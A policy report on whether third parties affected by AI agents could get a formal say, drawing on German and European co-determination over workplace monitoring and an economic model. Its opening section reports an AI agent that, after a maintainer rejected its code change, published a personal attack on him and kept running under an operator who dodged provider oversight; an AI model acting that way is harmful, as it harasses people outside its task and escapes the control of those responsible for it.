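# Giving Affected Third Parties a Formal Say in How AI Agents Behave: Evidence from Co-determination over Workplace Monitoring

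## Who is affected by an AI agent and what a formal say can mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, to carry out a task for someone. Many of those actions affect other people, such as those who receive the message or share the file. These people neither built the agent nor instructed it, and they currently have almost no part in writing the rules it follows. Whether they could have a formal say depends partly on institutions, and workplaces have had something similar for decades. In Germany and some other countries, employees elect a works council, a body that represents them to the employer and is separate from a trade union. The council decides certain matters jointly with the employer, a right known as co-determination. In Germany, these matters include monitoring technology, meaning any technical system that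 records or can record how workers behave or perform. A German works council can delay such a system until the two sides agree or a panel rules.

### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change, known as a pull request, to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It used an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The change promised a minor gain in speed and addressed a task labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh personally. The post accused him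 of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh (2026) published their account with his own analysis in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and supervised it with messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator says they had not read the attack before it was published. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person posing as one. He supports the first explanation by citing 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared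 faster than a person could have researched them. The case for it is weaker because nobody can verify an anonymous operator's story and because the operator let the agent run for six more days.

As far as Shambaugh knew, an attack of this kind was new, but unwanted contributions were already common. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests that maintainers flag as low-value AI output rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributors disclosed that they had used AI in only 14% of these pull requests.

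### The four roles

An AI agent's developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model and writes its general rules. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it its task. Rathbun's operator was both deployer and user. Rathbun had several developers, because the operator switched between models from different companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

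In a business, the deployer and the user are usually different parties with different interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopper (the user) who asks an agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent (the deployer) has a deal with that seller.

Shambaugh was neither of these, nor a developer. He was an affected third party, or outsider, meaning someone affected by what an agent does who holds none of the other three roles. The label describes a person's relation to a particular agent, so a maintainer who runs a coding agent is a user of that agent and an outsider to other people's agents.

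The boundaries between these roles are a little less clear in real cases. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate continuously with its own tools and accounts. OpenClaw comes with a default instruction file, and whoever wrote that file is somewhere between a developer and a deployer. The user may also be a machine, since *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request.

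Research on agents has covered users much more than outsiders. Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy by whether the user operates, collaborates, consults, approves or only observes. Rathbun's operator was close to an observer, but the scale has no place for a maintainer affected by the agent. Riedl and Desai note the same omission in computer science generally, where the standard model contains only an agent and its programmer or user. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also covers the third party they deal with. For instance, it addresses whether the third party knows that the agent is acting for someone else, so that they can judge whether to do business with that person. A rule like that would have been useful to Shambaugh. But Riedl and Desai are writing about online commerce, where the third party has at least entered a transaction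 and can walk away from it. Shambaugh did in effect walk away, and that led to the blog post.

### Where an agent's rules come from

A specification is the set of written rules for how an AI model or agent should behave, including both the document a developer publishes and the instructions a deployer writes. Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance for writing them. Four layers shape an agent's conduct, and a specification in the strict sense covers only some of them.

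A developer first trains a model, usually in three stages that Riedl and Desai describe. The model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, which commits it to no particular set of values. The developer then trains it on prompts paired with preferred answers. In the third stage, a second program scores the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make low-scoring ones less likely. The scoring program has learned from human judgements or is another AI model. Training gives the model tendencies, but nobody can read them off the model like a list of rules.

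The developer's published rules are the second layer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and no one else can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Next come instructions from firms that build applications on the model, then the user's instructions, then guidelines, which even hints in the context can override. OpenAI calls these firms "developers", but this report calls them deployers. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

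According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, a broad group of staff from different departments approves changes, and the public can send feedback. OpenAI says its models lag behind the text because it writes the rules up to three months ahead of what the models do, and because training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the rules. An outsider who got a favourable sentence into the document would therefore still have to check whether the models followed it.

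The next layer is the deployer's instructions, which for Rathbun were a short file in plain English. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to back down when right. Its only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file also invited the agent to edit it, and the operator could not tell Shambaugh when the line about not backing down was added or changed. Quite possibly, no human wrote that line. The last layer is the user's task, which here was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes.

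A maintainer's objection falls into the lowest category in OpenAI's ranking, "no authority", which includes quoted text and whatever a software tool returns to the model. Rathbun worked through GitHub's command-line tool, so a comment from Shambaugh would have reached the model as tool output. Under OpenAI's rules, a model may consider such a comment as information but by default should not treat it as an instruction. (Rathbun's operator kept changing providers, so these rules may not have governed the post.) The default is reasonable because anybody can hide a malicious instruction in a web page, and an agent that obeyed every stranger would be dangerous to its user and to other people.

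OpenAI's rules do protect outsiders elsewhere. One stated goal is to prevent serious harm to users "or others". The revised version also lists care among its five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. These protections may help outsiders a lot, but OpenAI writes them and the model interprets them, and outsiders have no procedure for disputing the wording or the interpretation.

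For example, OpenAI had a root-level principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, including by avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the task. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision moved this principle to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The practical difference may be small. Mowshowitz relays an AI model's opinion that users could already override the principle, and under a new root-level rule, models should treat side effects as real even in what looks like a test. But much of what a user would call a side effect happens to outsiders, who had no vote on the change.

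Under OpenAI's ranking, text without authority gains some when a higher-ranking instruction delegates it, so a deployer could tell its agent to stop whenever a maintainer asks. But the deployer could later delete that instruction. For protection against the deployer, an outsider needs a rule that deployers and users cannot override, which in OpenAI's case means a root or system rule, and training that makes the model follow it reliably. An operator who switches between companies' models, as Rathbun's did, could still avoid the rule unless several developers adopted it.

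The deployer matters too, because it makes the specific choices, such as whether a coding agent should have a blog at all. An outsider can't bargain with the deployer over those choices without knowing who it is, and Shambaugh didn't know.

### Degrees of a formal say

A say is formal when the people who hold it can insist on it. A developer who happens to read a complaint and act on it has done something useful, but the person who complained could not have required it. Formal rights differ a good deal in strength:

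| Degree | What the holder can insist on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice of a system or rule before it takes effect | An employer tells staff that the new telephone system will record the length of calls. |
| Consultation | A hearing before a decision that the other side still makes alone | A developer has to hear software maintainers before it changes its rules for coding agents. |
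| Reasoned reply | A written answer to objections | The developer has to publish its grounds for rejecting the maintainers' proposal that agents always identify themselves. |
| Veto with arbitration | A halt until there is an agreement or a ruling that replaces it | A works council stops software that logs keystrokes until a panel with a neutral chair settles its terms. |
| Seat on the deciding body | A vote on the decision itself | Employees of a large German company elect some of the members of its supervisory board. |

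These rights differ in what happens when the two sides cannot agree. If affected parties have only a right to information, consultation or a reasoned reply, the developer or deployer can go ahead. Having to give reasons puts some pressure on whoever made a weak decision, since journalists and courts can read them, but the decision stands. Under a veto, the developer or deployer cannot go ahead until the holder agrees. This gives the holder bargaining power even if they never use the veto, and gives the other side a reason to settle early. Arbitration limits this power, because a panel can impose terms on whichever side is holding out.

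A seat on the deciding body may give less power than a veto, although it looks like the strongest form of say. A minority of members can vote against every proposal and lose each time, and they may also owe loyalty and secrecy to the organisation whose board they sit on. They do learn of plans early, when the plans are still easy to change.

OpenAI's current practice roughly matches the first two rows, except that it is voluntary. The company publishes its rules and collects comments on them.

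### Why monitored workers are a useful comparison

When a call centre buys software to record and score its staff's conversations, the vendor corresponds to the developer, the employer to the deployer, and the supervisor who requests the weekly scores to the user. The workers on the phones neither built nor chose the software, but they can lose pay or their jobs over a bad score. Their position towards it is much like Shambaugh's towards Rathbun. Unlike Shambaugh, some workers have had enforceable rights over such systems for long enough to leave evidence in statutes, court files, surveys and company case studies. There is no comparable record of outsiders with a veto over AI agents.

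The comparison is limited because workers have three main advantages over outsiders. First, they have a contract with the deployer, so they know who it is, and the law can attach duties to that existing relationship. Second, the employer can list them from its payroll, whereas nobody could have listed in advance the people Rathbun would annoy. With a list, workers can elect representatives whose authority the employer cannot easily dispute. Third, workers can withhold effort. A call centre loses money when its staff work grudgingly, so management has its own reason to listen. Maintainers can refuse contributions, but an operator who pays little for each attempt loses little from a refusal, and most outsiders cannot refuse anything.

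A works council bargains with the employer, which is the deployer, over which functions to switch on, who sees the data, and how long to keep it. The vendor normally takes no part. A works council's success is therefore evidence about giving third parties a say in deployers' decisions, and it applies less directly to rules that a developer writes for everyone at once.

Three questions apply to each kind of evidence from workplaces. Does a formal say change the system's design, by removing a function or sending the data to fewer people, or does it only produce paperwork? How much delay does it cause, counting the systems that employers abandon? And can somebody capture the representatives, so that they serve the employer or one narrow interest instead of the people who elected them? The answers have to be read together. A council that approves every system within a week causes hardly any delay,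 but it could be doing so because the systems are harmless or because the employer controls it.

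## Laws and court rulings: how a works council can block monitoring technology

German works councils get their right over monitoring technology from one line of the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*), the 1972 law that sets out their powers. Section 87(1) lists fourteen matters that an employer cannot settle without the council. Number 6 covers the introduction and use of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of ..." (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). The same list includes working hours, leave schedules and bonus rates, so the Act treats monitoring as ordinary workplace business rather than a special privacy problem.

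The right covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction, so an employer also needs agreement before it switches on a new monitoring function in old software. According to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview for employers by the law firm Covington, a newly elected council can claim the right over a system that was running before the council existed. But employees have to elect a council first, and many German workplaces have none. The right also doesn't apply where legislation or a collective agreement already settles the matter. The usual example is the lorry tachograph. The law requires the employer to record driving times, so the council has nothing to decide.

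### From a purchase plan to a works agreement

Suppose a call centre wants software that records calls and scores the people who answer them. Section 90 requires the employer to tell the works council at the planning stage, because it covers plans for technical equipment and for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence". The employer must hand over the documents and discuss the effects on staff early enough for objections to influence the plan. Under section 80, the council can also ask at any time for whatever documents it needs. Both sections give the council rights only to information and consultation.

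Because number 6 applies as well, the two sides have to negotiate. The Act already requires them to meet at least once a month and to talk with "an earnest desire to reach agreement". It also forbids industrial action between employer and council, so the council cannot call a strike. The council's bargaining power comes almost entirely from the employer's need for its signature.

The employer and council sign a works agreement, which is a binding written contract. Employers can consult guides to drafting one for AI, such as *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) from Bitkom, the German digital industry association. The agreement applies directly to every employee it covers, and individuals cannot waive their rights under it unless the council consents. This prevents a manager from getting around limits on individual scoring by privately asking each call-centre worker to accept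 it, when they might be afraid to refuse. Either side can normally cancel with three months' notice, but on section 87 matters, including limits on call scoring, the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

### What happens when the two sides cannot agree

Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree on the chair or on the number of members, the labour court decides. The board holds a hearing and then votes, at first without the chair. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the next vote.

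Suppose each side appoints two members. The council wants the software to show only team averages, while the employer wants a score for each person. The first vote will probably be 2–2, and the chair will then break the tie. Both sides therefore have a reason to move towards something the chair might accept, such as individual scores that only a trainer can see.

The council's veto is not absolute, because the board's ruling replaces the missing agreement. If the council refuses to sign, the employer can call in the board without the council's consent. If one side appoints nobody to the board, or its members fail to turn up, the chair and the remaining members decide without them. The board must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. Covington describes its task as deciding whether an AI tool may be introduced and on what conditions, so the employer can lose too. Either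 side then has two weeks to challenge the ruling in the labour court on the ground that the board exceeded its powers.

The council has some practical advantages. The employer pays for the board, including the fees of the chair and of any members from outside the company, whichever side appointed them. The employer also has to keep the software switched off until the dispute is resolved. The board must act "without delay", but the Act sets no deadline. An employer therefore has much more reason to settle before the dispute reaches the board if it needs the software soon.

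### When the employer goes ahead alone

The veto has little effect if an employer can install the software first and negotiate later. This was a weakness in the veto's early years, because a council could get a court order only against a gross breach of the Act. In May 1994 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, recognised that councils have a general right to an injunction against measures that breach section 87.

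A council can now ask for a preliminary injunction to stop a rollout, or to suspend a system already running, until the employer completes the procedure. Covington adds that a court may treat a measure as ineffective if the employer took it without the council. For example, the court may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the AI system. To get a preliminary injunction, the council has to persuade a judge that the matter is urgent and show that number 6 applies, which is the issue in most of the case law.

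### From "designed to monitor" to "suitable for monitoring"

In September 1975 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a device counts as "designed to monitor" if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The case concerned the Produktograph, a recorder that logged when machines ran and when they stood still. It met the test because a stopped machine also gave information about the worker beside it. Under a literal reading, the phrase would cover only devices bought or built to watch staff, and nearly every employer could deny having one.

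This reading makes practical sense, because an employer can change its mind about how to use data after collecting it, and workers who know that a record exists may feel watched whatever its purpose. The courts justify it by the need to protect employees' personal rights, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. But this reading also makes the right extremely broad. Ius Laboris says that 80% of IT applications allow conclusions about their users' performance or behaviour, which would bring most office software under number 6.

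Later rulings widened the works council's right further. In 1984 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of service technicians who filled in reports by hand, which the company then evaluated by computer. The court held that the automatic evaluation was itself monitoring, even though no machine had observed the technicians. The ruling matters for AI because much AI analysis uses records a company already has. In a 2018 case about an ordinary spreadsheet for recording attendance, the court also declined to set a minimum threshold for the right to apply.

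In December 2016 the court applied number 6 to the Facebook page of a company that ran blood donation sessions. Visitors had posted complaints there about how the company's staff had treated them. The group works council (a council for several connected companies) wanted the whole page taken down. The court held that the page itself did not need the council's agreement but the function for visitors' posts did, because it published comments on the work of identifiable employees. Members of the public did the watching in this case, and the employer only provided the place where they could report what they saw.

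In April 2020 a labour court stopped a company from using camera images to check whether staff kept their distance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company sent the images abroad and anonymised them there. IOE's *Labour court decision on video surveillance for distance monitoring during COVID-19* reports that the court found a breach of co-determination despite the system's protective purpose and the later anonymisation.

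In July 2024, the Federal Labour Court removed another possible limit on co-determination by ruling that a headset system was suitable for monitoring even though it stored nothing. A clothing retailer had given the headsets to shop staff, and everyone using them, including managers, could hear what the others said. The court reasoned that staff had to expect that a manager could be listening at any time. The local works council still lost the case because the right of co-determination belonged to the council for the whole company.

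Public employees come under different courts, but their staff councils have a similarly worded right. The Federal Administrative Court also starts by asking whether a device is suitable for monitoring. It then asks whether a reasonable employee would have to expect monitoring and would therefore be under actual pressure. In a May 2023 case about the federal pension insurer's social media pages, it held that public comments can trigger the right, depending on the circumstances. The Facebook ruling is much simpler to apply to a private company with a similar page.

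The administrative court's test is closer to the harm the right exists to prevent, and it avoids hearings about ordinary software such as spreadsheets. But representatives must show how management will probably use a system when they may know little more than its name. Suitability is easier to establish because anyone can check it against a list of the product's functions. The difference would matter a lot to people outside an organisation, who usually know even less about its plans than its staff do.

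### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

Even the broad test has limits, as a Hamburg labour court ruling of 16 January 2024 shows. A medical technology company wanted to let its staff use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through the web browser. It published guidelines without involving the group works council. Employees who wanted to use the tool had to open private accounts and pay any costs themselves. The court rejected the council's application for an interim injunction to make the company block ChatGPT.

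On number 6, the court defined monitoring, according to Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024), as a technical device itself collecting information about employees' behaviour or performance and normally keeping it available to the employer. ChatGPT may well have recorded what each person typed, but the employer had no access to the private accounts and would not learn when, how or for what anyone used them. Data held by an outside company therefore did not put staff under pressure from their employer.

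The browser was a harder question because it stores the addresses of visited pages and so records that somebody opened ChatGPT. The court accepted that the browser was a technical device within the meaning of the Act. But Schulke and Papke explain in *Germany* that the company and the council already had an agreement on internet browsers, so the council had already used its right over them. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) warns employers that browser history can trigger the right even when the accounts are private.

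The council's other arguments also failed. It relied on number 1 of the list, which covers conduct in the workplace, but the court saw the guidelines as rules about how to do the work, which an employer may set alone. It also relied on number 7, on health protection, but the court found no concrete risk. The court reminded the company of its duty under section 90 to inform and consult the council about AI. However, a breach of that duty would not have justified an injunction, which shows how much weaker a consultation right is than a veto right.

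This ruling came from a first-instance court in interim proceedings, and other courts need not follow it. Part of its reasoning may also be outdated, since the headset ruling six months later did not treat recording as necessary. The result would probably be the same today, because an employer without access to an account can't monitor its use live either.

Under the ruling, a company can allow AI use without negotiating with the works council if staff use private accounts and the company does not know what they do there. Workers who fear surveillance may welcome this, but it puts the company's secrets at risk, because staff may paste them into accounts that the company does not control.

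### An employer dashboard: Anthropic's Smart Reports

Most large companies will prefer to provide the accounts themselves, and Schulke and Papke expect a different assessment for company accounts. The reason, according to Orrick, is that the employer can find out who uses AI programs on company devices, when, how often and why. Even a feature not usually thought of as surveillance can have this effect. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which can write the minutes of a meeting and so makes a technical record of who said what.

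A more direct case came up in November 2026, when the Austrian trade union federation, ÖGB (2026), objected to "Smart Reports", a feature from the AI company Anthropic that lets firms evaluate how their employees use AI. The federation says that the reports can show which uses count as inefficient or private, and that under certain settings a firm can trace results to individual employees. Its digitalisation expert, Sebastian Klocker, warned that companies might use such tools to monitor and rate their workforce, even when they stress that this is not the purpose.

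Under German law the stated purpose would hardly matter. If the federation describes the feature correctly, software collects the data automatically, and the employer can read the results and link them to a person, which the Hamburg court found missing in the private accounts. A dashboard like this probably falls under number 6. An employer could reply that it leaves the individual setting off, but the system is still suitable for monitoring if a manager can turn that setting on later. A version that offered only totals for a large workforce would be harder to decide. For small teams, the Federal Labour Court has applied the co-determination right even to group figures when pressure on the group reaches its members.

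A German council could therefore insist that the individual setting stay off, or that only certain people see the reports. If the employer refused, the council could take it to the conciliation board. Any agreement would bind only that employer, and Anthropic could keep offering the same feature to every other company.

### Paid experts and the limits of data protection

A works council has to understand a monitoring system to object to it. Austrian works councils have long had strong rights over electronic surveillance but have made little use of them, often because they lacked expertise, according to *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an older account by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions.

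German councils have long been able to call in outside experts at the employer's expense, but only when they needed one to do their job properly, and employers often disputed the need. The Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 amended section 80(3) so that the law treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer can also agree on a permanent expert. In practice, they still have to agree on the person, the task and the fee, so a reluctant employer can cause some delay. The Act also does not define AI, so the two sides can still dispute whether a simple scoring tool qualifies.

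The same reform added the reference to AI in section 90 and a rule that guidelines for selecting staff need the council's approval even if an employer uses AI to draft them. Both additions mostly spelled out what a court would probably have decided anyway. The rule on experts is more useful because it gives the council expert help it could not easily pay for.

A council's expert will often find data protection problems, but the council has limited power over them. In December 2024 the higher labour court of the state of Hesse held that data protection as such is not a matter for co-determination. The employer is responsible for complying with data protection law. The council's general duties include checking that the employer obeys laws made for the benefit of employees, but it cannot use number 6 to negotiate how the employer complies with data protection law. In practice, monitoring and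 data protection overlap. A council may bargain for early deletion of call scores because old scores allow monitoring over a longer period, and early deletion also protects the data.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Number 6 covers some of these problems, because targets usually depend on measurement, but it does not cover a tool that makes work worse without recording anyone.

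### Consent in Austria and the Netherlands, consultation in France

Other countries draw the line in different places:

| Law | What triggers the right | If the representatives refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 | Technology suitable for monitoring behaviour or performance | A conciliation board can replace their consent. |
| Austria, section 96 | Control systems that affect human dignity | The employer cannot use the system, and no board can replace their consent. |
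| Austria, section 96a | Systems that process staff data beyond basic personal details and qualifications | An arbitration board can replace their consent. |
| Netherlands, article 27 | Arrangements aimed at or suitable for monitoring attendance, behaviour or performance | A judge can replace their consent. |
| France, Labour Code | New technology, and means of monitoring staff | The employer can go ahead once the consultation is over. |

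Austria has the only absolute veto among these, but it covers a narrower range of systems. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) confirms that using a system under section 96 without a works agreement is unlawful. An arbitrator can't override the council's refusal, so a lot depends on whether a system affects human dignity. The federation's examples are video surveillance, GPS tracking and the recording of work performance through the tools people use, which sounds much like Smart Reports. If a system goes further and violates human dignity, an employer may not use it even if the council agrees.

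Dutch legislators wrote "suitable for" into the statute, so courts there did not have to interpret the wording broadly, as German courts did. When a Dutch works council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission. The judge grants it only if the refusal is unreasonable or if weighty organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. If the employer never asks for the council's consent, the council can declare the decision void in writing within a month. A Dutch council with a good reason for refusing is arguably in a stronger position than a German one, because the judge has to let a reasonable refusal stand unless the company's reasons are weighty, while a German board can look for a compromise from the start.

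Staff representatives in France look much weaker on paper. The employer must consult their elected body, the social and economic committee, but then decides alone. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it brings in an expert. If it misses the deadline, the law counts its silence as a negative opinion, and the employer can proceed. The employer pays 80% of the cost of an expert on new technology, and the committee pays 20%.

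French courts have nevertheless stopped AI tools that employers introduced too early. In February 2025 the court at Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had started piloting several AI applications while the consultation was still going on. The company argued that it was only testing them. The court found that the pilot was a first stage of deployment because employees were already using the tools, and it suspended them until the consultation ended.

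So a consultation right can also delay a system, if a court will enforce the duty to consult first. In Germany, the Hamburg court refused to do that for section 90. But the French suspension protects only the procedure. Once the committee has given its opinion, even a hostile one, the company can switch the tools back on unchanged. The committee has then gained some time, some documents and perhaps some publicity.

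### Rules at EU level

European Union law mainly adds weaker rights for workers, to information and consultation. Under article 26(7) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. High-risk systems include some that influence hiring, promotion, dismissal or performance ratings. Covington notes that authorities can fine an employer for failing to give this notice. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so the duty may not bind employers yet. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

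Article 26(7) does not let representatives delay a system once they know about it. The Act leaves countries free to keep or pass laws that protect workers better, so section 87 still applies. As Aloisi and De Stefano note, the duty in article 26(7) does not cover software outside the Act's definition of AI, whereas in Germany even a plain spreadsheet can trigger co-determination.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for a smaller group, people who find work through apps for deliveries, rides and similar services. It gives them a right to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must also consult workers' representatives about automated systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country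 must pay reasonable costs for the representatives' expert. Many of the individual rights extend to self-employed people, who have no employment contract with the platform. This makes the directive relevant to third parties affected by AI agents, who also have no such contract, although a platform at least knows who its couriers are.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) was still urging governments to adopt the necessary laws. The directive's effect will depend on what laws they pass and who enforces them.

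For ordinary employees, the next step would be the Quality Jobs Act. In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament sent the Commission recommendations on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or assess workers. The Commission then consulted employers and unions until 28 September 2026, with algorithmic management among five priorities. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the responsible Commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt a proposal in early December. Parliament and the member states would still have to negotiate it.

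Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to set common minimum rights, including risk assessments before and during use, a ban on intrusive surveillance and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining over how systems are designed and introduced, because workers who hear about software shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it. Germany may be moving the other way. Its governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, and has asked employers' associations and unions to work out how.

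## A formal model: when a say for workers makes monitoring more profitable

If workers' representatives have a right to hold up monitoring technology, the employer may have to wait, negotiate and accept limits on software it has paid for. But monitoring can make people work less willingly, and an employer that agrees limits with the representatives may lose less of its workers' goodwill. Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) modelled this trade-off in *Contested Transparency* to find out when representation makes monitoring more attractive to an employer.

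### How the employer sets the wage and the worker chooses effort

The model has one employer and one worker, who dislikes being controlled. The employer first sets a wage w and decides whether to buy a monitoring system. The worker then chooses effort e at a personal cost of δe²/2, where δ measures how unpleasant effort is.

The work succeeds with probability αe, where α is the productivity of effort, and otherwise fails. A success is worth Δ more to the employer than a failure. The employer detects a failure with probability μ, in which case it fires the worker without pay, and the worker takes an outside option worth w₀, such as another job. If the employer doesn't detect the failure, it pays the wage as usual. This rule is a bit harsh, because a worker who tried hard but had bad luck can also lose the wage.

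The worker's best choice is

e = αμ(w − w₀)/δ

So the worker tries harder when the job pays much better than the alternative, when the employer is likely to notice a failure, and when effort is productive or not too unpleasant. The employer knows this and picks the most profitable wage. Wage and effort then come out as

w = ½ [w₀ + Δ/μ − δ(1 − μ)/(αμ)²]

e = (1/2δ) [α(Δ − μw₀) − δ(1 − μ)/(αμ)]

### What monitoring changes and what representation changes

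Monitoring has four effects in the model, and representation alters two of them:

| Effect | What monitoring does | What representation does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation cost | The employer pays a fixed amount k. | No change |
| Discipline | Detection (μ) rises, so the threat of dismissal is more credible. | Detection rises less, because representatives limit the use of data for punishment. |
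| Commitment | Effort becomes more unpleasant (δ rises), because workers feel distrusted or less attached to the job. | Effort becomes less unpleasant than under monitoring alone, because workers had a part in setting the terms. |
| Productivity | Effort achieves more (α rises), because the data help with training and organisation. | No change |

Weaker discipline costs the employer money, while restored commitment earns it some. To compare them, the model uses the expected wage bill, which is the wage multiplied by the probability of having to pay it: ω = [1 − μ(1 − αe)]w. (The paper prints this without the α, evidently by mistake.) Representation raises the employer's gain from monitoring if

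αΔ × (change in effort) ≥ change in ω

where both changes compare monitoring with representation to monitoring without it. In other words, the extra successes have to be worth at least as much as the extra wages. The formulas alone can't say whether this holds, so the economists turned to survey data, where they found slightly more monitoring in workplaces with representatives.

### A worked example

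The numbers in this example were invented for this report to illustrate the model. The outside option and the value of failed work are 0, the productivity of effort is 1 throughout, and a success is worth 1.2. Profit is measured before subtracting the implementation cost, and the worker's payoff is expected pay minus the cost of effort.

| Case | μ | δ | Effort | Wage | Profit | Worker's payoff |
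|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.267 | 0.444 | 0.071 | 0.213 |
| Monitoring, no representation | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.319 | 0.568 | 0.163 | 0.138 |
| Monitoring with representation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Limits on use, but commitment does not recover | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.150 |

With monitoring and representation, effort is (1.2 − 1.2 × 0.2/0.8)/2.4 = 0.375, so the work succeeds 37.5% of the time and brings in 0.45 on average. The employer pays the wage with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, at an expected cost of 0.281, which leaves a profit of 0.169.

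Compared with monitoring alone, representation brings in 0.067 more from successes and costs 0.061 more in wages, so the condition narrowly holds. If commitment does not recover, the employer loses 0.083 from successes and saves only 0.020 in wages.

Now suppose the system costs 0.05 to implement. Profit falls to 0.113 without representation and 0.119 with it, both still above the 0.071 the employer earns without monitoring. If commitment does not recover, profit falls to 0.050 and the employer is better off without the system. With detection at 0.8, representation must lower the cost of effort from 1.6 to about 1.22 before the employer gains from it, which means undoing nearly two-thirds of monitoring's damage to morale.

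Representation makes monitoring more profitable for the employer and much more bearable for the worker, but the worker's payoff is still highest with no monitoring at all. A council that cared only about this worker would therefore have a reason to demand limits so strict that the employer gives up the purchase.

### Bargaining costs and delay

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, was less favourable to representation. It assumed that representation changes all four effects, with bargaining adding to the implementation cost and limits on the data removing some of the productivity gain. The later version drops these last two assumptions. The earlier one seems closer to German practice on costs, since a German employer pays for the conciliation board and often for the council's expert.

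These costs matter a lot when the gain is small. In the example, the employer earns only 0.0055 more with representation than with monitoring alone, so a bargaining cost of 0.006 would more than offset the gain.

Neither version includes time, but the example allows a rough estimate of how delay affects profit. While the two sides negotiate, the employer earns 0.071 instead of 0.169. If the software would otherwise be in use for five years, a delay of just over three months cancels the gain from representation. A larger gain would offset a longer delay, but a slow council can still reduce profit overall, even if it improves morale.

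### Does monitoring really reduce commitment?

In this model, representation can make monitoring more profitable only if monitoring harms commitment. If the cost of effort in the example stayed at 1 whatever the employer did, monitoring would earn 0.296 without representation and 0.226 with it.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports an online experiment that paired 244 "workers" with 244 "managers". The workers moved sliders on a screen to exact positions for a piece rate. In some rounds they earned nothing unless they reached a minimum number, and either the manager or an algorithm decided whether this minimum applied. Control by a human raised performance and control by an algorithm made no difference, although the researchers had expected control to lower performance. But workers under human control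 were less likely to trust their manager with any money in a later game.

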